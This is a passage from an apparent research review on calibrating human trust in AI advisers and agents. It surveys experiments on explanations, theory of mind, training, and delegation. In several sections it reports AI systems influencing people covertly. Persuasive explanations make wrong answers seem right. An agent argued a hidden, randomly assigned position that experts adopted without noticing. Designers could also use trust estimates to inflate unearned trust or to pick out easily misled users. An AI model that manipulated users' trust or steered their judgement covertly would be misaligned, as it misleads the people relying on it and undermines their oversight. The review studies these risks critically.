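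After each mission, players rated the adviser on trustworthiness, how comfortable they felt depending on it, and whether it had improved their score and coordination. Teams high in either teamwork or taskwork potential rated it higher than teams low in both, and teams high in both rated it highest. The test statistics imply that teamwork potential accounted for about 6% of the variation in these ratings and taskwork potential for about 4%.

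Teams with higher scores thought better of their own teamwork but not of the adviser, so their opinion of the adviser depended more on the members' own characteristics than on how the mission went. Their trust may still have been well calibrated, because a team can do badly even with good advice. Checking this would require a separate measure of how good the advice was. The researchers found no clear sign that teams performed better with the advisers than they would have without them.

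These results are also correlations, and they are less certain than they appear because the analysis treats 1,095 missions as separate teams. Only 276 people took part, and one of them played up to 131 times, so a single person's liking for AI advisers could influence about 12% of the data. The advisers had no memory of earlier missions, so they could not adjust their advice for repeat players.

### Whether the rescue task needed theory of mind

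In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) attributes the advisers' limited success to the tasks, which players could do well without much social interaction, so an adviser's theory of mind had little to contribute. Gurney argues that because inferring people's beliefs takes computation and can introduce errors, an agent should do it only when people have different information and the situation is too complex for simpler reasoning. Gurney co-wrote a paper on the Southern California adviser and so knows the programme well, but offers no new data.

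The results of Study 3 fit this criticism. The messages with the best record, such as the number of victims awaiting transport, require only counting. However, the players had different information. For example, the medic knew about injuries and the engineer knew which areas might collapse. Someone had to work out who needed to know what, but the players could do this themselves by talking and leaving markers. The task may therefore have required theory of mind from the players but left little for the adviser to add.

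It is also possible that the advisers inferred players' thoughts badly, or inferred them well but sent unhelpful messages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to switch the inference or the message on and off. Two smaller experiments each did this with one of the two.

### A kitchen partner with and without theory of mind

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI partner with and without the inference. Their 68 participants made burgers in a simulated kitchen with the partner, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Unlike the ASIST advisers, this partner also did part of the work.

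At regular intervals, a theory-of-mind module used the game history to write a short description of the player. In one case, it wrote that the player seemed to put the most urgent orders first and liked to start with the bread. A second module used the description to adjust the partner's plan, for example by changing which order to work on. A third could use the description to write the player a message of up to ten words. Everyone also played with a version that lacked the first module, and nobody knew which version was which.

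Participants were in four groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows their average best scores:

| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Partner only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Across all 68 people, the module changed the average score by −0.2 points. The margin of error is at most about 8 points, roughly half the value of the lowest-scoring burger, so a large benefit is unlikely. In an earlier test with an artificial teammate, the average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it, but each version played only ten games, so that difference could be due to chance.

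People nevertheless felt that the partner with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. They based this more on its actions than on its messages. Although people could also send messages, most averaged fewer than one per game.

The result supports Gurney's argument, but only for tasks where little is hidden. Both partners could see every order, every ingredient and each other's movements. About the only thing left to infer was what the other player intended to do next, and that usually became obvious within seconds.

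### A fetcher that shows what it believes

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) varied whether people could see an AI's inferences about their goal, while the AI made those inferences in every condition. In the game, the player walks to one of four workstations, and an AI "fetcher" has to work out which one and bring the right tool. The AI starts by giving each station a 25% chance. Whenever the player moves away from a station, it multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four to total 100%.

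For example, a first step away from stations C and D leaves A and B with a probability of 47.6% each. If the next step is towards A and away from the other three, A's probability rises to 94.8%, just short of the 95% at which the fetcher commits. One more step in the same direction raises it to 99.7%.

The researchers analysed data from 279 people in three groups. One group never saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another always saw them, and the third could click a button to see them. The number of steps needed to finish hardly differed between the groups (*p* = 0.97). Satisfaction (*p* = 0.11) and reported workload (*p* = 0.24) did not differ significantly either.

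Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing the fetcher's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on participants' written comments, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Of the people who always saw the fetcher's beliefs, 49% described trying to influence it, while 36% of those who never saw them described being confused by it. The display may well have helped some people understand the fetcher, but the ratings do not show that they found it a better partner.

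The fetcher had to infer the player's goal because nobody told it which tool to bring. It did so in every group, so the experiment cannot show how much the inference helped. The results do suggest that telling people what an agent thinks they intend may add little when they can already see how it responds. This could also explain why the ASIST advisers' statements about players' minds had no measurable benefit. A stricter test of Gurney's argument would give teammates private information that they could not easily share, and randomly turn the adviser's inference on or off.

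### Training the people instead

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried to improve teamwork by training the people. Thirty crews of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Two participants in each crew acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

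Ten crews received each kind of training:

- **Coordination training.** In a practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- **Trust-calibration training.** The crew learned that the pilot was still in development and would make mistakes, so they would need to be persistent. In practice, it was slow to reply and they had to send a message again.
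- **Control training.** The crew learned only the basic tasks.

Each crew then flew five missions, with failures from the second mission on. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer's screen losing its flight data. Others were failures by the pilot, such as misunderstanding messages or flying towards an enemy position while reporting the correct course.

After coordination training, crews sent more information before anyone asked for it. They also photographed targets more efficiently than the control crews and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The researchers had expected this training to help crews handle equipment failures, but it made no clear difference. Crews with trust-calibration training did not perform significantly better than the control crews.

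These comparisons have an advantage over the ASIST correlations because the researchers chose each crew's training before the missions began, so a crew's difficulties could not have affected which training it received. However, the efficiency analysis overstates how certain the difference is, because it treats hundreds of targets as separate results although there were only 30 crews. The two special kinds of training also did not differ significantly from each other in efficiency.

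The effect on trust is harder to interpret. At the end, crews with trust-calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than other crews did, but a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference. Even if the trained crews did trust the pilot more, their trust was not necessarily better calibrated, because all the crews dealt with the same unreliable pilot and the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with how often the pilot was right.

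### Adaptation on both sides

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) proposes changing both the agent, as ASIST did, and the people, as the drone experiment did. Person and machine would continuously adjust their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other to improve both trust and team performance.

Their model centres on "relationship equity", a running balance of how much two partners have helped and burdened each other. This balance influences whether they rely on informal understandings or explicit agreements. Each partner also predicts how trustworthy the other is, judges the risk of working together as they do now, and revises the prediction after seeing what happens. Either can try to correct the other's trust, for example by lowering expectations that are too high.

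De Visser and colleagues support the proposal with studies of how people respond to automated systems. In one, people supervised four simulated drones. When one drone was right only 70% of the time and people could see how each drone performed, they also checked the three perfect drones more than necessary. Combining performance information with training gave the best results. In another study, people's electrical brain signals differed depending on whether the algorithm they were watching was reliable, but the algorithm did not respond to these signals. In a third, people rated a GPT-based moral adviser as trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it.

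None of these studies involved a machine that adapted to a person while the person adapted to it. This could create new problems. For example, the calibration training taught drone crews to repeat messages when the pilot did not respond. An adaptive pilot that treated repeated messages as a sign of distrust would misread these crews.

A direct test of mutual adaptation would need four groups of teams: untrained people with a fixed agent, trained people with a fixed agent, untrained people with an adaptive agent, and trained people with an adaptive agent. To justify the extra complexity, the teams with both training and an adaptive agent would have to outperform the teams with only one of them, as well as the teams with neither.

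## Misleading explanations and the limits of acceptable influence

An agent that can correct a person's trust can also distort it through explanations, because a language model can argue fluently for wrong answers as well as right ones. In the *Adjust for Trust* experiments, doubtful users saw convincing explanations whether the answer was right or wrong. Other experiments from 2026 measured how far such explanations mislead people, and the results are relevant to whether an agent should estimate a person's trust at all.

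### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from medicine to history. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers had discarded the least convincing ones beforehand. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

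In about 65% of cases, people based their trust on the explanation itself. Their average trust in these cases was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

The near-tie covers only part of the data. People gave their reason after seeing the answer, and someone who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge, so the 65% may leave out some of the errors people caught. Across all ratings, trust on a seven-point scale averaged about 4.81 for right answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. That gap is a safer measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and it is still small.

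The gap also depended on the subject. People trusted wrong answers 1.0 to 1.3 points less than right ones in mathematics, law and history, but slightly more in medicine and business. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones on the hardest questions, which they were probably least able to check.

Fan and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI in general:

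| Initial trust in AI | Approximate number of people | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trust | 5 | 5.78 | 4.61 | −1.17 |
| Some trust | 79 | 5.12 | 4.80 | −0.32 |
| Neutral | 65 | 4.67 | 4.33 | −0.34 |
| Some distrust | 35 | 4.40 | 3.86 | −0.54 |
| Strong distrust | 4 | 3.60 | 3.65 | +0.05 |

People who began with strong trust lost the most trust when the answer was wrong, while those who began with strong distrust gave low ratings either way. But each of these groups had only four or five members, judging by the number of ratings. The larger groups show no steady trend, and people with some distrust reacted more to errors than people with some trust.

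Fan and colleagues conclude that people with high initial trust are among the most vulnerable, and write that the strongly trusting group trusted wrong answers more than any other group did. But in their figures, the group with some trust rated wrong answers higher, at 4.80. The strongly trusting group was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Strong distrust lowered people's trust in right answers at least as much as in wrong ones, so it reflected poor resolution rather than good judgement.

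Age and education showed a clearer pattern. People under 25 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while every older group had a gap of about 0.5 or more. People without a bachelor's degree also had smaller gaps than graduates. All these comparisons treat one person's 40 or so ratings as independent, which makes them look more certain than they are. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance.

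### Explanations for problems that users cannot solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problems themselves. The model's answer was right half the time, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

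Five groups saw different material with the answer. One kind was the reasoning trace, the text that a model generates before it answers. The last column adds under-reliance and over-reliance, and guessing would score 100%:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 94% |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 84% |
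| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 79% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 85% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 79% |

People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with a trace as with arguments for and against, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the latter improve people's judgement, and that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided explanation partly fits their description, because people accepted more wrong answers with it than with no explanation. Arguments for and against made people more cautious, which is an advantage where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

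The researchers defined "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation (47%) and lowest with arguments for and against (41%). On problems that people said they could not solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with arguments for and against, and 59% with the trace.

These differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation has a standard error of about 7 points.

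People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind, although they accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time.

### Explanations and delegation in a quiz tournament

People who can judge the answers for themselves may use explanations differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players worked with 16 AI agents. The format separated delegation from accepting advice. In one kind of question, an agent could answer on its own unless the team muted it, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and shut the team out of the question. In the other kind, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores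 and explanations before making a final decision.

Teams delegated mainly according to the agent's recent accuracy, and muted agents more often on topics where the agents did badly. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on. But they made 73% of their muting decisions later than was best in hindsight.

Explanations were more closely related to whether people accepted an answer they could see. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and checked which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that people would choose it. Answers were more likely to be right when a language model rated the explanation as coherent and as showing a good understanding of the question. People were more likely to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or shared words with the question. Only one feature,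 the use of specific evidence from the question, was among the strongest predictors of both. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues.

Nobody assigned explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may simply have been better. With 57 features, a few would also pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Players named the explanation as their reason for a decision in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents. The tournament therefore gives little reason to think that better explanations would improve delegation, which players based on the agent's record.

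### The dispute over modelling a person's trust

One argument for estimating each person's trust is that a single message cannot suit everyone. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and one user expects 90% while another expects 60%. A warning that lowers both expectations by 15 points corrects the first user but leaves the second at 45%, further from the truth than before. An agent that estimated each user's trust could warn the first and give the second its reasons. Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar defence against misleading explanations, in which a system would predict how vulnerable a user is and adapt, for example by stating its uncertainty more strongly.

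Better information would solve part of this problem without a user model. If both users learn that the assistant is right 75% of the time, the first has reason to lower their expectations and the second to raise them. But people don't always act on such information. Okamura and Yamada's drone pilots could see a reliability indicator throughout, yet most of those who got no warning kept choosing the drone in the storm. The case for modelling trust is strongest where giving everyone accurate information has already failed.

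The main objection is that an agent could use an estimate of someone's trust equally well to raise trust it has not earned. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant argued for its answers when trust was low and gave reasons for doubt when trust was high. If a company removed the reasons for doubt, every remaining explanation would push trust upwards, whether the answer was right or wrong. Similarly, a prediction of who is easily misled would help an attacker choose targets. Gor and colleagues warn that even their finding that experts rely too little on AI could be used to encourage blind trust.

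Adapting what people see also means withholding information from some of them. Under Srinivasan and Thomason's rule, doubtful users never saw the case against an answer, and users with moderate trust saw no argument at all. When the program has to estimate users' trust, it will misjudge some of them and withhold information from the wrong people.

A designer could reduce this harm by using the estimate only to decide what appears first, and keeping everything else one click away. A designer could also give everyone arguments for and against, as Palod and colleagues did, which needs no estimate. But in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, constant counter-explanations helped less than ones that appeared only when trust was high, so treating everyone alike may be less effective.

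### Truth, disclosure and purpose

The easiest test of acceptable influence is whether the message is true. The "AI is thinking" message is false, and a robot that fails on purpose to lower someone's trust is just as deceptive. But true statements can mislead too. An assistant with 75 successes and 25 failures could remind a doubtful user only of the successes. A stricter test is whether the message brings the user's expectation closer to the agent's actual accuracy on the current task. Researchers can measure this by asking users, before and after the message, how accurate they expect the agent to be.

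Another test is whether the user knows about the modelling, which rules out methods that depend on secrecy. A robot that gives bad advice to people who will do the opposite would lose its influence once they knew, but a warning about a storm should still work. In Amitai and colleagues' game, players did about equally well whether or not they could see what the AI inferred about their goal, which is some evidence that openness need not hurt performance. But trust is a more delicate subject than the choice of workstation inferred in the game. Someone who reads that they seem to trust an assistant too much may resent it, or may behave differently to change the estimate. Disclosing the modelling in the terms of service would inform hardly anyone. Users would have more control if they could see the estimate, correct it and turn it off.

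Purpose is harder to judge, because one message can look the same whether its designer wants better decisions or more use. The difference shows over many decisions. Imagine that a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the assistant is right on 55 of them. At first the user accepts its answer half the time, at random. One redesign makes the user accept 70% of all its advice. Another makes them accept 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong:

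| Design | Right advice accepted (of 55) | Wrong advice accepted (of 45) | All advice accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5 | 22.5 | 50 | 50 |
| More acceptance | 38.5 | 31.5 | 70 | 52 |
| Better discrimination | 33 | 18 | 51 | 60 |

A company that counted only accepted advice would choose the redesign that increases acceptance, even though that redesign adds only 2 correct answers and the redesign that improves discrimination adds 10.

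An outside evaluator could also check whether a system ever reduces its own use. A system that aims at correct reliance should reduce its use whenever the agent is worse at the task than the person.

Aiming for correct reliance is not enough to make influence acceptable, since a designer could pursue that aim with false messages. Whether reliance is correct also depends on the user's goals. If someone knowingly delegated to an agent to save attention, the agent would be treating a sensible choice as a mistake if it kept warning them.

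### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, it also forbids personalization from overriding anything above guidelines, the lowest level of instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines and places truthfulness a level higher. Personalization could therefore justify a gentler tone for a doubtful user, but not a false statement. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, outside developers who build on its models to follow the personalization rule.

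OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This is close to the distinction between helping people rely on an agent correctly and getting them to use it more, although OpenAI would have to decide which time on the site is beneficial. OpenAI also promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and about significant adaptations of that behaviour. Its examples are system messages and local laws, so it is unclear whether a user would be told about an agent's estimate of their trust.

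OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section, added in October 2025, that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Emotional reliance differs from over-reliance on advice, since people can accept wrong answers from a program they have no emotional attachment to. The notes also describe a section added on August 18, 2026, called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", a title that fits the aim of calibrated trust more closely.

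*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It sees a stronger case for clear rules where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical. Influence on users' trust may be such a case, because a misled user often has no way to notice.

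Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models always do. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target, and has released a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models follow it. Anthropic promises to report where its models' behaviour differs from what it intended, for example in the system cards it publishes. Either company could test reliance specifically by turning personalization on and off at random and measuring how much right and wrong advice people accept in each case.

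## Professionals who delegate work to language-model agents

Someone who asks an assistant one question can accept or reject the answer, but someone who delegates a whole task gets back a finished product that contains many choices the agent made. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. Unaware of this assumption, the teacher carefully checks the price against the aquarium's website, has the agent buy the tickets, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

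Long tasks make it harder to calibrate trust because users make few of the choices themselves. In coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Feedback also comes late. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* learned after every question whether the assistant had been right, but the teacher found out only at the aquarium. Users may also be unable to judge the result. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. A person who could not have done the analysis will struggle to judge the methods.

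### Twenty professionals and one hiring assessment

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with the same agent. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists, which gave applicants several days.

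The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. An agent that received only the instructions tended to do this badly. For example, it might introduce an error called label leakage by labeling everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then using meeting attendance to predict that label. The resulting model can have an accuracy above 90% without having learned anything about who leaves.

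Ma and colleagues graded each notebook for completeness and validity, and checked whether participants could explain what they had built. The more people delegated, the more complete their notebooks were (a correlation of 0.59) and the less they understood them (−0.73). Their results also varied with how they began:

| First approach | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task description into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
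| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |

One designer sent the agent only two prompts and submitted a complete notebook, but scored zero for understanding. A data scientist got full marks for understanding but completed only an eighth of the notebook.

The time limit may explain part of this trade-off, since people with several days could both finish the work and study it. The scoring may also contribute, because the researchers left out questions about parts of the model a participant had not reached, so those who built less had less to explain.

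According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers report no significant correlation between delegation and validity. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 contained label leakage (7 of the 9 by novices and 4 of the 6 by experts). If one fewer novice notebook had contained leakage, the two rates would have been identical.

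Expertise was more closely related to understanding. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but with so few people, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert had split the whole job among three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. Expertise therefore seems to help only if the person uses it to examine the work.

People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their output at the end (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. Trust also correlated with expertise (0.51), and only one of the 20 participants was an expert with low trust, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

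Participants also rated how much control they usually keep when working with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control during the task than they had reported, and none kept more. Their ratings may still have been accurate for their usual work, but novices might overestimate how closely they would supervise an unfamiliar task if an agent asked them.

### An agent with a randomly assigned opinion

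Label leakage is an error, but many professional choices have more than one reasonable answer. People usually assume that the expert still makes these choices when an agent does the work, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what difference something made. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. Before that, they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure farms' productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost (Turner,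 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent received its position in a hidden instruction, along with directions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

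Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so participants should have chosen that option about half the time without any persuasion. Out of 100 decisions, that leaves about 50 in which they would have chosen differently, and the agent changed their choice in 36 of those, or 72%. This assumes that nobody rejected an option just because the agent favoured it.

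Already having an opinion only partly protected people from the agent's influence. Those who had taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). However, its positions on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the methods that produced the estimate. The prediction analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but a flexible choice of analysis is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the analytical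 decisions.

Afterwards, participants could usually recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

KIberblick's headline claim that experts follow the agent without noticing goes further than the evidence. Someone who has to justify a method will naturally give reasons for it, and a person convinced by a good argument may see no need to mention its source. Herdagdelen and colleagues likewise leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a colleague reading these justifications would probably think the analyst had reached the conclusion independently. Counts of who made each decision, such as the 70% figure for coding sessions, may also overstate how much people decide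 for themselves.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on participants. But the trial included only 50 people, too few to rule out moderate differences. If the researchers split them into two equal groups, they could easily miss a gap of less than about 14 points in how often each group followed the agent. All the participants had professional experience, so the trial provides little evidence about novices.

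### Calibration without a correct answer

If both options are defensible, there is no wrong advice to accept, so the standard over-reliance rate becomes zero divided by zero. The under-reliance rate has a similar problem, because rejecting the agent's option is no more a mistake than accepting it. Herdagdelen and colleagues could measure how much the agent influenced people, but not whether those people relied on it too much.

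Such influence does not necessarily make an individual analysis worse. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and the agent may improve the rest of the work. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative might reasonably prefer the AI-assisted analysis, even if the method was effectively chosen at random.

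The harm is easier to see across many analyses. In a hypothetical case, 100 teams study similar programmes, and their own preferences divide evenly between two methods. If they all use an agent that prefers one method, and follow it as often as these participants did, 86 will choose that method and 14 the other. Readers could mistake this for strong agreement among independent experts, a false consensus that the researchers warn about, according to IT之家. Random assignment prevented this in the trial, but users of a real model may all encounter the same preference.

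A defensible option can also be wrong for a particular user. A cooperative short of land may care most about yield per hectare, while one short of money may care more about yield per unit of cost. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a result "task-valid" if it satisfies the stated task and "user-valid" if it also suits the user's circumstances. The teacher's ticket price was task-valid but not user-valid.

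Calibrated trust needs a different test when a task has no single correct answer. An evaluator could ask the user to name the main alternative, say how it would change the result, and explain why the chosen option suits their purpose. A user who can do all this may still have followed the agent's recommendation, but they understood what they were accepting.

IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest the agent could give the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, because people who had already taken a side often changed it when the agent disagreed.

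### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested how people respond to seeing alternative analyses. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each looked at AI-generated analyses of two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between capuchin monkeys. Experts had designed nine defensible analyses for each question, with results that ranged from positive to negative.

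For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine, in a chart that linked each result to the choices behind it. They gave their own estimate before and after. The researchers measured over-reliance by the weight of advice, which here was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Likely range |
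|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the task's complexity (1–9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the presentation (1–9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Productive mental effort (1–9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

If someone's first estimate was 10 units from the extreme result, a change of −0.28 means they moved about 3 units less towards it. Seeing nine analyses had no clear advantage over seeing three.

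The comparison probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because an agent that gives one result will not always give the most extreme one. People also predictably end up closer to the middle when they can see the middle result. The experiment shows that people use alternatives when they have them, but it does not show that their judgement improves, because the middle result may be wrong.

Participants also remained about as certain as before. Seeing several analyses hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even though some of the results pointed in opposite directions. The display corrected their reliance on one extreme number, but it did not clearly improve their sense of how uncertain the question was.

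Participants seldom thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model that the agent could have used instead. But unlike the teacher, the participants had no personal circumstances that were relevant to the questions, so the study does not show whether people can pick the alternative that suits them.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried showing people the agent's choices while it was still working. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors, but most found the record of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and some got more absorbed in that work than they had intended.

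The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's work and lists decisions that the user's request left open, along with ideas to explore. In an app for planning a shared meal, for example, it could point out the formula the agent had chosen for the number of dishes. Users can discuss half-formed ideas in Sidecar without changing the main agent's work.

Sixteen people created web apps and videos with and without Sidecar. With it, they felt less distracted and more involved, and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also found the work more mentally demanding, especially when suggestions looked too many steps ahead. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, gives these figures:

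| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Median rating for considering new alternatives | 4 | 6 |
| Median rating for mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |
| Median wait | 72 seconds | 76 seconds |

These results concern attention and effort, so they do not show whether people deferred less to the agent's bad choices. The comparison condition also had no side chat, so an ordinary second chat window that listed none of the agent's decisions might have kept people on the page just as well.

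### Checking plans and questioning answers

An agent can also show its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much people were involved at each stage.

Involvement helped people fix imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which could improve the results, but it did not calibrate their trust in the outcome. He et al. suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent even when it was wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

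A plan shows the user what the agent will do, but not what else it could have done. If the teacher's agent had proposed to "find the group price", that step would have looked sensible, and the teacher would not have seen the assumption about residency. This may be one reason reviewing a plan protects users less than it seems to, though nobody has directly compared plan review with the Washington or Google DeepMind displays.

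Records of ordinary conversations give some idea of how often people question an assistant unprompted. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers. Of these, 368,644 responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

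People did not necessarily over-rely on the other 71.3% of answers. Many may have been right, and some users will have checked them elsewhere. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, and they studied chat conversations rather than long agent runs.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, so users often had little to inspect. Questioning was concentrated in some conversations, perhaps because some users are more sceptical or some topics invite more doubt.

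### Whether delegation erodes the ability to oversee agents

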